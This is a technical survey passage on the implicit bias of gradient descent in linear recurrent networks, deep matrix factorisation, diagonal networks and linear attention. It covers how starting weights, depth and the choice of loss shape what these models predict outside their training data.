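With enough data and time, the coefficient at every lag within the training length becomes correct. But if the data don't fully determine the response, the bias towards short lags remains even at zero loss. Suppose the only training sequence has a 1 at lags 0 and 5, zeros elsewhere and the label 1. If we ignore the random initial response, the scaled convolution ends with a coefficient of 0.978 at lag 0 and 0.022 at lag 5. A convolution without scaling factors would end with 0.5 at each.

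### Experiments with wide networks

Emami and colleagues first trained a network with 1,000 states on noisy data from a random teacher with 4 states. They used 50 sequences of length 10 and full-batch gradient descent. The network and its scaled convolution had the same training and test error curves.

To see how wide the network has to be, Emami and colleagues trained students with 10, 40 and 200 states on data from a 20-state teacher. As the width grew, the training curves approached those of the scaled convolution, and at 200 states the two almost coincided.

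In another experiment, the target was a delayed copy of the input. As the delay increased, test error rose for the recurrent network and the scaled convolution but stayed nearly constant for an ordinary convolution.

A preference for short memory can also help when data are scarce. The researchers trained networks on recordings of 52 neurons from a macaque's somatosensory cortex, made while the animal moved a cursor to targets. The scores below are R² on test data, the share of the variance that a model explains, for the two directions of movement:

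| Training data | Direction | Recurrent network | Scaled convolution | Ordinary convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 minutes | x | 0.604 | 0.605 | 0.586 |
| 4.5 minutes | y | 0.426 | 0.423 | 0.392 |
| 51 minutes | x | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.657 |
| 51 minutes | y | 0.591 | 0.586 | 0.603 |

With little data, the recurrent network did better than the ordinary convolution, and with the full recording it did slightly worse. The theory predicts this pattern, but the differences are small and come from a single recording. None of these experiments tested sequences longer than those in training.

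### Short memory and few states

This short-memory bias doesn't contradict the preference for few states that Cohen-Karlik and colleagues describe, because the two results concern different starting weights.

The learning speeds ρ_j keep their initial values in the wide limit, but in a small network they change as A changes. With one state and weights a, b and c, the response at lag 10 is a¹⁰bc, and its derivative with respect to a is 10a⁹bc. The factor 10a⁹ rises from 10⁻⁸ at a = 0.1 to 3.9 at a = 0.9. Once training has raised a to fit short lags, the response at long lags also changes quickly.

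Extrapolation depends on a link between lags, which the wide limit also removes. Since the gradients for different lags are orthogonal, training on lags 0 to k − 1 leaves the response at every later lag j at its random initial value, which has variance ν_B ν_C ν_W^j. For a memoryless target, this adds little error. With the variances above and k = 3, the later lags add at most 0.039 to the expected squared error, however long the sequence.

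A very wide random network fails to extrapolate when the target has long memory. For example, the response of the earlier teacher with eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 settles at 0.5. A balanced student can learn this teacher from sequences of length 5, but a very wide random network that fits the same sequences has a response near zero at long lags, and each extra time step adds at least 0.25 to its expected squared error.

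The number of states alone doesn't determine which of the two behaviours occurs. Emami and colleagues found a close match with the convolution at 200 states, but the balanced students of Cohen-Karlik and colleagues still showed the threshold near 2d* at that width. In the wide limit, B and Vᵀ start in unrelated directions and barely move relative to their lengths, so the network never approaches balance.

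Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) show in *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks* how long memory can develop from small initial recurrent weights. They train linear networks to integrate white noise. A perfect integrator outputs the running total of its inputs, so its response is 1 at every lag. They find that a low-dimensional system of equations, which tracks a single outlier eigenvalue of the recurrent weights, describes the learning. So one eigenvalue can supply memory at all lags, whereas the wide network has to learn each lag separately.

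Bordelon and colleagues also study a damped oscillation as the target, where the equations track a pair of complex conjugate eigenvalues. A symmetric A has only real eigenvalues, so the extrapolation theorems for balanced networks don't cover this task.

A small training error also does more harm when the task requires longer memory. If a student learns an eigenvalue of 1.01 for the integrator instead of 1, its response at lag 100 is 2.7 instead of 1, and it keeps growing. With 0.99, the response at lag 100 is 0.37. For a teacher with eigenvalue 0.5, an error of the same size changes the response by at most about 0.01 at any lag. Long memory requires an eigenvalue close to the edge of stability, where small errors accumulate over many steps.

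### Zero loss in classification

Changing the loss also changes the bias. In classification, the label y is 1 or −1, and the network's prediction is the sign of its output. The margin m is y times the output, so it is positive when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss is the sum of exp(−m) over the training examples. In *Implicit Bias in State Space Models and Linear Autoregressive Training*, Katzhendler, Yehudai and Vardi (2026) analyse gradient descent on this loss for linear recurrent networks and finite training sets with sequences of different lengths.

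Unlike the squared error, the exponential loss is positive for all finite weights. It can approach zero only if every margin grows without limit, which makes the weights diverge. Their direction, w/‖w‖, where w is the vector of all weights, can still converge.

An exponential loss that tends to zero also constrains the network less. It only requires the output to have the right sign on each training sequence, with a growing margin, and doesn't fix the first k numbers of the impulse response.

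For a sequence of length l, the response to the first input is CA^(l−1)B. This has degree l + 1 in the weights, with l − 1 factors of A and one each of B and C, so doubling all the weights multiplies it by 2^(l+1). The margins of longer sequences can therefore grow faster. Each example enters the gradient with a factor exp(−m), where m is its margin. If one margin grows like ‖w‖³ and another like ‖w‖⁴, the example with the faster-growing margin soon contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

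### Effective degree

The highest degree in the formula doesn't always determine how fast a margin grows, since its highest-degree terms may vanish in the direction that the weights take. Katzhendler and colleagues therefore define an effective degree along the training path. Let p be a polynomial, p^ν its part of degree ν, and w̄ the limit of w/‖w‖. Then p has effective degree ν if

- p(w)/‖w‖^ν tends to a positive constant times p^ν(w̄), which is not zero,
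- p(w)/‖w‖^j tends to zero for every j > ν, and
- the gradient of p meets the same conditions with each power of ‖w‖ lowered by one.

Their theorem has three assumptions:

- The loss tends to zero.
- The direction of the weights converges.
- Every training margin has a whole-number effective degree.

Under these assumptions, the limiting direction is that of a first-order stationary point (a KKT point) of the problem of minimising ‖w‖² subject to two constraints. Examples with the smallest effective degree must have a margin of at least 1, and all other examples must have a nonnegative margin. Both constraints use only the part of each margin at its effective degree, and the margins that must reach 1 include the positive constant from the definition.

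The proof first shows that the examples with the smallest effective degree, and among them those with the smallest normalised margins, dominate the gradient. It then tracks how gradient descent shifts weight between these examples and shows that the gradient aligns with w̄ along a subsequence of steps.

### Examples with lengths 1 and 3

Consider a network with one state and weights a, b and c, and two training sequences with label 1. The sequence (1), of length 1, has margin bc, which is a polynomial of degree 2. The sequence (−1, 0, 1), of length 3, has margin bc − a²bc, which has degree 4.

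When gradient flow starts at a = 0.5 and b = c = 1, the longer sequence pushes a towards zero while b and c grow. Eventually a shrinks roughly like exp(−b²/2), so the term a²bc vanishes and both margins grow like bc. Both margins then have effective degree 2, and the limiting problem is to minimise a² + b² + c² subject to bc ≥ 1. The solution with positive b and c is (a, b, c) = (0, 1, 1). Training approaches this direction, so the resulting classifier depends only on the last input.

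If the longer sequence is instead (1, 0, 0), its margin is a²bc. If a, b and c all reached 3, the two margins would be 9 and 81, and their factors in the gradient would be about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³⁵. Only the longer sequence's margin contains a, so a would almost stop growing, and a²bc would then grow no faster than bc. Under gradient flow from a = b = c = 1, a levels off near 1.5 while b and c grow forever. The margin a²bc then grows like ‖w‖² but has no part of degree 2, so the third assumption fails.

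The same difficulty arises in any linear recurrent network whose training set includes a sequence of length 1. That sequence's margin doesn't contain A, so the assumptions can hold only if every margin has effective degree 2.

Margins can grow at different rates when even the shortest sequence involves A. With the sequences (1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), both with label 1, the margins are abc and a²bc. From positive starting weights with b = c, training approaches these directions:

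| Training sequences | Effective degrees | Limiting direction of (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |
| (1, 0, 0) | 4 | (0.71, 0.50, 0.50) |
| Both | 3 and 4 | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) |

When both sequences are present, the shorter one alone determines the direction.

### No guarantee for longer sequences

The constraints in this theorem concern only the training sequences, so they don't require correct predictions on longer ones. The limiting direction doesn't determine those predictions either, because multiplying all the weights by r multiplies the response at lag j by r^(j+2), which changes the relative influence of early and late inputs.

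For example, suppose the teacher has weights a = 0.5 and b = c = 1. It gives both (1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) the label 1, as in the last row of the table. On the longer sequence (1, 0, 0, −1), it outputs 0.125 − 1, which is negative. A student that has reached a = b = c = 3 outputs 243 − 9, which is positive. Further training increases the influence of the first input and makes the error worse.

This student has one state and b = c, so it satisfies the symmetric initialisation throughout training. With the squared population loss at length 3, a perfect fit would imply that it matches the teacher at every lag. Two sequences are very little data, but the theorem has no condition on the amount of data that would exclude this failure.

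### When the assumptions hold

The effective degree can depend on the starting weights. Katzhendler and colleagues construct a polynomial model in which a margin has effective degree 2 for starting weights in one region and 4 for starting weights in another.

The third assumption can also fail because the degree isn't a whole number. The paper's example is a linear autoregressive model, which predicts the next element of a sequence from the previous ones and then uses its prediction as an input. With two weights, three prediction steps and a start at (−2, 1), the margin grows like ‖w‖^(3/2). The theorem doesn't cover this run, even though the loss tends to zero.

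The researchers checked the assumptions on small synthetic data sets and on ten handwritten digits, which a recurrent network read row by row for 14, 21 or 28 rows. The assumptions appeared to hold in many runs. In the autoregressive experiments, the effective degree was often below the algebraic degree. Examples with the smallest effective degree ended with larger normalised margins, as the theorem predicts. The researchers discarded runs that didn't fit the data or ended with a loss above 0.001, and averaged over five of the remaining runs, so the results don't show how often ordinary training meets the assumptions.

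## Feed-forward linear networks: unseen matrix entries and input directions

A feed-forward network has no lags, so extrapolation here has to mean something other than longer sequences. In matrix completion, it means correct values for matrix entries that the training data leave out. The network is a product of weight matrices, W = W_L ⋯ W_1, where L is now the number of layers. Training compares W with a target W* only at the observed entries:

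ℓ = ½ Σ (W_ij − W*_ij)², summed over the observed pairs (i, j).

In network terms, observing entry (i, j) means seeing output i when the input is the j-th unit vector. The hidden layers are wide enough for W to be any matrix, so a perfect fit can have any values in the unobserved entries.

Balance alone does not narrow this choice, because every perfect fit can be written with balanced layers. Any square matrix has a singular value decomposition W = PΣQᵀ, and setting W_1 = Σ^(1/L)Qᵀ, W_L = PΣ^(1/L) and every layer in between to Σ^(1/L) gives balanced layers whose product is W. Gradient flow that starts at such a fit stays there. In recurrent networks, all balanced perfect fits agree once the training sequences are long enough, but in the matrix case they do not, so the result depends on the path that training takes, usually from a small initialisation.

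### Why large singular values grow faster

Let G be the matrix of errors W_ij − W*_ij at the observed entries, with zeros elsewhere. Each layer follows the gradient-flow equation given earlier for feed-forward networks, with −G in place of the error E, so its gradient contains the weights of every other layer.

Gradient flow preserves balance, so neighbouring layers stay aligned and share their singular values. If σ_r is a singular value of the product, each layer then has the singular value σ_r^(1/L). Let p_r and q_r be the left and right singular vectors that belong to σ_r. The change in layer l passes through the L − l layers above it twice, once in the gradient and once in the product, which gives a factor σ_r^(2(L−l)/L). The l − 1 layers below it give σ_r^(2(l−1)/L) in the same way. Multiplied together, these are σ_r^(2−2/L) for every layer, so the L layers together give

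dσ_r/dt = L σ_r^(2−2/L) g_r,  where g_r = −p_rᵀ G q_r.

g_r measures how strongly the remaining error pulls on that singular value. With one layer, the exponent is zero, so the speed doesn't depend on σ_r. With two layers, a singular value of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than one of 1 for the same g_r. The factor is 464 with three layers and 1,000 with four.

With a small initialisation, this difference in speed makes the singular values grow one after another. Suppose that W* = diag(2, 1), every entry is observed, and a two-layer network starts at W = αI. When the first singular value is halfway to its target, the second is already 0.12 for α = 0.01 but only 0.0014 for α = 10⁻⁶. Both singular values still reach their targets because the data determine the whole matrix. But when entries are missing, the first singular value may grow enough to fit all the data before the second has grown,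 leaving W close to a rank-one matrix.

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019), Arora and colleagues observed this behaviour in matrix completion. In their runs, deeper products ended with a few large singular values and many small ones, and the gap widened with depth. *Adaptive and Implicit Regularization for Matrix Completion* (2022) reports that deep products completed low-rank matrices better in practice than two-layer products or a standard method that penalises the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values).

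### Rank one or smallest norm

Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 3 and an unobserved entry w in its second. If the matrix has rank one, its determinant w − 6 is zero, so w = 6. A single-layer network that starts at zero would predict w = 0, because the gradient for an unobserved entry is zero and training never changes it.

A two-layer network with a small initialisation behaves differently. At W ≈ 0, the errors are the negatives of the observed values, and the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 0) has singular values 3.26 and 1.84. The linearised equations then give growth rates of twice these values. When the first singular value of W reaches order 1, the second is at most of order α^0.43, or about 0.0025 for α = 10⁻⁶ if we ignore constants. W is then nearly rank one, so fitting the three observed entries brings w close to 6.

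For several years, the leading hypothesis was that gradient descent on two-layer products finds the perfect fit with the smallest nuclear norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, trace this conjecture to 2017 work by Gunasekar and colleagues, who also found that gradient descent tends to reach low-rank solutions from small starts. Arora and colleagues instead conjectured that no norm could describe the bias in general.

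For the matrix with entries 1, 2 and 3 and a missing entry w, the norm hypothesis and a preference for low rank predict different values of w. The square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, or 14 + w² + 2|w − 6|. This is smallest at w = 1, where the nuclear norm is 5, so the norm hypothesis predicts 1. A preference for low rank predicts 6, where the determinant is zero and the nuclear norm is 7.07.

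Razin and Cohen use the determinant to settle such cases. For L ≥ 2, the exponent 2 − 2/L is at least 1, so as a singular value approaches zero, its rate of change shrinks at least in proportion to its size, and it cannot reach zero in finite time. The determinant of W, whose absolute value is the product of the singular values, therefore never changes sign. If the determinant is positive at the start and training converges to a perfect fit, w − 6 cannot be negative, so w is at least 6 and cannot end at 1, however small the initialisation.

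### An entry that grows without limit

When the other entries are fixed, the missing entry must be larger for the matrix to have rank one if the observed entry diagonally opposite it is smaller. Suppose the two off-diagonal entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is ε and the top-left entry is missing. The matrix has rank one only if the missing entry is 1/ε, which is 100 for ε = 0.01. Razin and Cohen's main example uses ε = 0, where no completion has rank one. Every perfect fit then has determinant −1, so a network that starts with a positive determinant can approach zero loss but never reach it at finite weights.

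As long as the determinant is positive, W_11 W_22 > W_12 W_21. At a loss of ℓ < ½, no observed entry is off by more than √(2ℓ), so

|W_11| > (1 − √(2ℓ))² / √(2ℓ).

The right-hand side grows without limit as the loss tends to zero, so every norm of W tends to infinity, even though the perfect fit with W_11 = 0 has nuclear norm 2. W also approaches the set of rank-one matrices, and Razin and Cohen bound its distance from that set by 3√2 √ℓ. They also track the effective rank, a continuous version of rank based on the entropy of the singular values. Among the perfect fits, the effective rank is 2 at W_11 = 0, about 1.06 at W_11 = 10, and tends to 1 as W_11 grows.

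For two layers and the start W = αI, we can also work out how fast the entry grows. W then stays symmetric. Write a for the unobserved entry, b for the off-diagonal entries and c for the bottom-right entry. The flow is

da/dt = 2b(1 − b),
db/dt = (a + c)(1 − b) − bc,
dc/dt = 2b(1 − b) − 2c².

Late in training, b is close to 1 and c is close to 1/a. The second equation then gives 1 − b ≈ 1/a², and the first becomes da/dt ≈ 2/a², so a grows like (6t)^(1/3).

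| Training loss | Lower bound on the unobserved entry | Approximate training time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8.1 | 170 |
| 0.00005 | 98 | 170,000 |
| 0.0000005 | 998 | 170 million |

A real run would stop with a finite value in the missing position, and the size of that value would depend mostly on when the run stopped. If the true entry is 0, each further reduction in training loss makes the prediction worse, whereas in the recurrent case a lower loss tightens the bound on the error at later lags.

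The result depends on the sign of the determinant at the start. If a two-layer network starts from balanced weights whose product has 0 on the diagonal and α off it, the determinant is −α². The diagonal stays at 0, the off-diagonal entries grow to 1, and training ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm. The same missing entry can therefore go to infinity from one balanced start and to 0 from another that is equally small. Razin and Cohen show that the determinant is positive with probability 0.5 under many common random initialisations, including independent Gaussian layers.

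The divergence result also depends on the loss tending to zero. Razin and Cohen prove that it does for two layers initialised at αI with α between 0 and 1, and test other initialisations and depths only experimentally. In those experiments, the unobserved entry grew as the loss fell, both for balanced initialisations and for layers drawn independently. The effect was stronger with smaller initialisations, smaller step sizes and balanced layers, and with three or more layers than with two.

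The observed entries don't need to include a zero either. In their second theorem, the lower bound on the size of the missing entry falls gradually as ε moves away from zero. By the determinant argument, a perfect fit from a start with positive determinant needs W_11 ε ≥ 1, so the completion is at least 10 for ε = 0.1 and at most −10 for ε = −0.1. Measurement noise that changed this observed entry from 0.1 to −0.1 would therefore move the prediction by at least 20.

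### The positions of the observed entries

Low rank can determine a missing entry only if the observed positions link it to the rest of the matrix. These links form a graph with a node for every row and every column, where each observed entry joins its row to its column. If the target has rank one and no zero entries, the observations determine it if and only if this graph is connected. In the example with 1, 2 and 3, the three entries connect both rows and both columns, so they determine the missing 6.

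If only the diagonal entries 1 and 2 are observed, the graph has two disconnected parts. The matrix with rows (1, √2) and (√2, 2) fits these entries and has rank one. But if a network starts with diagonal layers, for instance at W = αI, the error matrix G is diagonal and all layers stay diagonal. Training ends at diag(1, 2), which has rank two. This matrix has the minimum nuclear norm among perfect fits, so the result agrees with the conjecture of Gunasekar and colleagues but not with rank minimisation.

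If a row has no observed entries, the corresponding row of G is zero, so the same row of the last layer W_L never changes. With a small initialisation, the network then predicts values close to zero for the whole row, whatever the other rows contain. The same holds for a column with no observed entries, because the first layer's weights for that input never change.

When three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are observed, it matters less which entry is missing. Razin and Cohen's second theorem covers all four positions, and moving the missing entry off the diagonal only reverses the required sign of the determinant.

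### Would random fits do as well?

Low-rank fits may be more common than others, so that any method of finding a perfect fit would tend to find a low-rank one. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) test this idea in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* with a procedure called Guess and Check, which repeatedly draws all the weights at random until a draw fits the training data to within a fixed tolerance.

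Guess and Check provably fails in wide networks. As the hidden layers grow wider, the probability that a draw fitting the data is accurate on unseen measurements approaches the probability for a draw made without using the data. With Gaussian weights, the two probabilities differ by at most order 1/√k, where k is the width. This happens because the product of very wide random layers has almost independent Gaussian entries. A draw that happens to have 1, 2 and 3 in the observed places still has a fourth entry centred on 0, not 6.

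For the comparison with gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues use an earlier theorem by Soltanolkotabi and colleagues, which shows that gradient descent on a two-layer linear network approximately recovers a low-rank matrix, with a probability that tends to 1 as the width grows. The theorem requires extremely small starting weights, with a variance of at most order k^(−27/2) before the usual scaling by width. At k = 100 that is 10⁻²⁷, ignoring constants.

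This theorem does not apply to matrix completion. It assumes a restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements of every low-rank matrix to have nearly the same total size as the matrix itself. A matrix whose only non-zero entry is unobserved has rank one, but all its measurements are zero, so the property fails if any entry is unobserved. The property can hold when each measurement mixes all the entries with random coefficients.

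Depth has the opposite effect on random fits. Alexander and colleagues prove that for a rank-one target of norm 1, the probability that a fitting draw is inaccurate falls at least as fast as 1/L, where L is the depth. The proof again assumes the restricted isometry property, and rescales each draw so that the product has norm 1. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one even without any data, so in a deep network the low-rank bias can come from the architecture alone.

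Their experiments used rank-one 5 × 5 matrices with 15 measurements. As the width of a two-layer network increased, Guess and Check got worse until it was no better than chance, while gradient descent stayed accurate. As depth increased up to ten layers, Guess and Check approached the accuracy of gradient descent. The theorem on width assumes a fixed tolerance, so it doesn't rule out that random fits would be accurate at every width if the tolerance were small enough.

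### Diagonal networks and equal starts

A network with a single output has only one singular value, so a preference for low rank does not favour one fit over another. Suppose the single training example is again x = (1, 2) with label 2. From a small initialisation, a fully connected linear network of any depth ends near the weights (0.4, 0.8), as the single layer did, because the updates to each row of its first layer are still multiples of (1, 2). It therefore predicts about 0.4 on the test input (1, 0). The weights (0.4, 0.8) are the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

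Diagonal layers change this because each input then has its own chain of weights. To allow negative coefficients, theorists use two such chains and subtract one from the other:

β = u^L − v^L,

with powers taken entry by entry, and the output is β_1x_1 + β_2x_2. If u and v both start with every entry equal to α, then β starts at exactly zero for every α. The size of the start therefore has no effect on the initial function, but it does affect which fit training reaches.

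For L = 2, gradient flow on the single example gives β_1 = 2α² sinh(s) and β_2 = 2α² sinh(2s), where s grows until the example fits. When α is large, s stays small, sinh is nearly linear, and β_2 is about twice β_1, as in the minimum-norm fit. When α is small, s has to become large, sinh is nearly exponential, and β_2 leaves β_1 far behind. A similar calculation for L = 3 gives the last column:

| Start α | Prediction on (1, 0), L = 2 | Prediction on (1, 0), L = 3 |
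|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.387 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.0057 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0000075 |

All eight networks fit the training example. Small initialisations lead to the sparse fit (0, 1), and extra depth brings the network closer to it for the same α. Whether this fit extrapolates well depends on the true weights. If they are (0, 1), the correct prediction is 0. If they are (2, 0), which is just as sparse, the correct prediction is 2, and the minimum-norm fit comes closer than (0, 1) does.

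Bartolomaeus and Rauhut restate a theorem by Woodworth and colleagues that covers any data set that can be fitted perfectly. From equal starts, gradient flow converges to the perfect fit that minimises a particular convex function of β. With two layers, this function is roughly quadratic in entries much smaller than α², which favours a small Euclidean norm. In entries much larger than α², it grows only slightly faster than |β_i|, which favours a small sum of absolute values, or ℓ1 norm. In the example, (0, 1) has a smaller ℓ1 norm than (0.4, 0.8), 1 compared with 1.2.

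The two-layer case can also be described in terms of feed-forward balance. Setting w_1 = u + v and w_2 = u − v gives β = w_1w_2, an ordinary two-layer diagonal network, and gradient flow follows the same path at a different speed. An equal start u = v = α becomes w_1 = 2α and w_2 = 0, so the imbalance w_1² − w_2² starts at 4α² and remains constant. In the table, a strongly unbalanced network therefore finds the minimum-norm fit, while a nearly balanced one finds the sparse fit.

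Bartolomaeus and Rauhut prove that gradient descent converges when its steps are small enough. It reaches the same limit as gradient flow started from slightly shifted weights, where the shift is at most proportional to the step size. In their experiments with 100 weights and 20 measurements, gradient descent recovered a target with three non-zero weights from an initialisation of β_i = 10⁻⁵. The size of the initialisation affected their error bound much more than the step size did.

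### Unequal starts

With L ≥ 3 layers, the relative sizes of the starting weights u_i(0) affect the fit even when all of them are tiny. As the starting weights shrink, gradient flow approaches a fit that minimises a weighted ℓ1 norm, to which a positive entry β_i contributes β_i / u_i(0)^(L−2). For L = 2, every entry has weight 1 in the norm. For L = 3, a coordinate that starts three times larger than another has a third of its weight in the norm.

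On the example, the fit (2, 0) costs 2/u_1(0) at L = 3 and the fit (0, 1) costs 1/u_2(0). The first is cheaper if u_1 starts more than twice as large as u_2. With v starting equal to u in each coordinate, or with the v chain left out, the results to the digits shown are:

| Starting values of u | Prediction on (1, 0), L = 2 | Prediction on (1, 0), L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.010 | 0.00001 |
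| (0.03, 0.01) | 0.088 | 2.000 |

At L = 3, a difference of 0.02 in one starting weight moves the prediction from 0 to 2. Shrinking both starting weights by the same factor brings the prediction back towards 0 at L = 2, but not at L = 3, because there the ratio of the two costs stays the same.

The two chains can also start at different values within a coordinate. Bartolomaeus and Rauhut show in an appendix that the path of each β_i then depends on u_i(0) and v_i(0) only through their geometric mean and ratio. They also show that if the flow converges, its limit is the minimiser of a modified convex function. If u_i starts larger than v_i, this function penalises positive values of β_i less than negative ones.

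The training example x = (1, −1) with label 1 shows this preference. The coefficient vectors (1, 0) and (0, −1) both fit it and have the same ℓ1 norm. With three layers, if every u_i and v_i starts at the same value, training ends at (0.5, −0.5) by symmetry, which predicts 0.5 on the input (1, 0). If every u_i starts at 0.02 and every v_i at 0.01, the positive coefficient grows faster and training ends near (1, 0), which predicts about 1 on the same input.

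### A part of the input domain without data

Similar differences in speed determine what a network predicts when one input variable never varies during training. Let the output be b + βx, where x can be 1 or −1, and suppose that every training example has x = 1 and label 1. Fitting the data requires only that b + β = 1, so the prediction on the unseen input x = −1, which is b − β, can be any number.

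Suppose the bias b is a single weight that starts at 0, while β = u² − v² with u and v both starting at α. Gradient flow then gives β = 2α² sinh(4b). For α = 0.01, b fits almost the whole label before β has moved much, and training ends at b = 0.995 and β = 0.005. The network's output then barely depends on x, and its prediction on the unseen input is 0.99. For α = 1, β moves faster than b, training ends at b = 0.11 and β = 0.89, and the prediction is −0.78.

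If b has the same two-layer form and the same start as β, both receive identical updates and end at 0.5, so the prediction at x = −1 is 0. A small start therefore makes the network ignore the unvarying input only if the constant term has fewer layers than that input's coefficient. Ignoring the input is correct when the true label is always 1. When the true label is x, the correct answer at −1 is −1, and the network with α = 0.01 is off by almost 2.

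## Linear attention: new tasks, longer prompts and shifted inputs

The networks considered so far learn a single target and store it in their weights. With in-context learning, each input, called a prompt, contains labelled examples of a new task with its own target, and the network must label one more point without changing its weights. Extrapolation then means predicting accurately for tasks, prompt lengths or input distributions that did not occur in training.

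Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, analyse this for a single layer of linear attention trained on linear regression tasks. They prove that gradient flow converges to a global minimum, whereas the theorems for recurrent networks assume that training succeeds.

### A regression task in every prompt

A training prompt consists of N examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_N, y_N) and a query x_q. Each input is a vector with d entries, so d no longer stands for a state dimension. The inputs are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and covariance Λ. Every prompt has its own task vector w, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the labels are y_i = wᵀx_i. The correct answer for the query is wᵀx_q.

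Attention is the operation by which transformers combine the elements of a sequence. It compares the query with every example and adds up the examples' values, weighted by similarity. Standard attention first passes the similarities through the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them add up to 1. Linear attention leaves this step out. If we set to zero the weights that this task doesn't need, the layer outputs

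ŷ = v · (1/N) Σ y_i x_iᵀ U x_q,

where the d × d matrix U comes from merging the layer's key and query matrices, and v is a single value weight. Despite its name, the layer is not linear in the prompt, because each term multiplies y_i, x_i and x_q.

The prediction depends on the weights only through the product P = vU. With Λ̂ = (1/N) Σ x_i x_iᵀ, it equals wᵀΛ̂Px_q. Averaging the squared error over tasks and prompts and setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

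E[Λ̂²] P Λ = Λ².

For Gaussian inputs, E[Λ̂²] = ΓΛ, where

Γ = (1 + 1/N) Λ + (tr Λ / N) I,

so the minimum is at P = Γ⁻¹. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) gives the same minimum but, as *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) points out, does not prove that training reaches it.

On a test prompt with M examples, the trained layer therefore predicts

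ŷ = x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ (1/M) Σ y_i x_i.

One gradient descent step on the prompt's examples, starting from zero weights, gives the average of y_i x_i, and Γ⁻¹ rescales this average. In the experiments in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022), a trained linear attention layer matched one gradient step almost perfectly, even on inputs unlike those in training.

### Where the proof uses the starting weights

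Zhang, Frei and Bartlett start from

v = σ,  U = σΘΘᵀ,

where Θ is any matrix for which the squared entries of ΘΘᵀ add up to 1. All other weights that could affect the output start at zero. The scale σ must satisfy σ²√d ‖Γ‖ < 2, where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. For d = 20, N = 40 and Λ = I, this allows any σ below 0.54. The value weight ends at 1.71, so the start doesn't have to be tiny.

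The proof has four steps:

1. The other weights stay at zero. Training contains the tasks w and −w equally often. If we flip the sign of w and of these other weights, the label and the prediction both change sign and the loss stays the same. This is a reflection symmetry like the one that keeps recurrent networks symmetric.
2. The two factors stay balanced. Gradient flow conserves v² − ‖U‖², where ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U, and this difference starts at zero. It is the feed-forward conservation law for a two-layer network with one hidden unit.
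3. The value weight v stays away from zero. A layer with v = 0 outputs 0 for every prompt, and the starting weights already have a lower loss than that. To leading order, the advantage is σ² tr(Λ²ΘΘᵀ), which is positive because ΘΘᵀ is positive semidefinite. The bound on σ prevents higher-order terms from cancelling it. Since gradient flow never increases the loss, v cannot reach zero. Balance adds a positive lower bound, because U would have to be small whenever v was, and the loss would then be too close to that of a zero output.
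4. The loss converges to its minimum. The gradient for U is v times a matrix that vanishes only at vU = Γ⁻¹. With v bounded below, the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant μ times the distance of the loss from its minimum. This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and it makes the excess loss shrink at least as fast as e^(−μt).

The recurrent theorems have no counterpart to the third and fourth steps, which establish convergence.

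The sign of the starting matrix matters. If Λ = I and U starts at −σI/√d with v = σ, the factors are still balanced, but v and U both shrink to zero, and the layer ends up predicting 0 for every query.

All global minima of this population loss compute the same function, so the initialisation only needs to let training reach one of them. In the recurrent case, the starting weights also affect which solution training finds. Once the linear attention layer reaches a global minimum, the architecture and the training distribution determine how it behaves outside training.

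### Training from other small starts

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, study small random starts without requiring U to be positive semidefinite, but still set the unneeded weights to zero. Their layer adds the outputs of several heads, each with its own v and U. They show that it is equivalent to a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the products of each entry of x_q with each entry of the average of y_i x_i. The only fixed points of training are zero weights, which are unstable, and the global minima, so from a small start the loss plateaus and then drops once.

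For Λ = I and very small starting weights, they find the whole time course. The layer predicts s(t) times the one-step gradient estimate, with

s(t) = e^(2√d t) / [γ(e^(2√d t) − 1) + √d/σ²],  γ = 1 + (d + 1)/N.

The formula is exact for any σ if a single head starts at U = σI/√d and v = σ. With d = 20 and N = 40, s reaches half its final value at t = 0.63 for σ = 0.1 and at t = 1.66 for σ = 0.001. In both cases, the rise from 10% to 90% takes 0.49 units of time. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz constant in the convergence proof gives a much looser bound, which for σ = 0.1 only guarantees that the excess loss halves every 9,400 units.

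Practical transformers keep the key and query matrices separate. With rank-one keys and queries, each head contributes a product of three factors, and the model has 2^d fixed points that compute different functions, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of Λ. In simulations from small random starts, Zhang, Singh and colleagues find that the model learns the eigenvectors one at a time, beginning with the one with the largest eigenvalue. Their scalar equations for this path assume a particular form for the weights.

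In their example, d = 4, N = 31 and the eigenvalues are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. According to their formulas, the loss falls from 1 to 0.64, 0.38, 0.21 and finally 0.14, with a plateau before each drop. A model whose training stops on the plateau at 0.38 has learned two directions and outputs 0 for any query along the other two. If all test queries lie along the weakest direction, this model does no better than one that always predicts 0.

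*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) describes the same sequence as a race among inactive heads. All of them turn towards the largest component that no active head covers, and the first to cross a threshold learns it. The sequence also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) analyses an idealised spectral optimiser and finds that all heads learn at the same time. It assumes infinitesimal starting weights that are already aligned with the eigenvectors, but suggests the alignment may be unnecessary.

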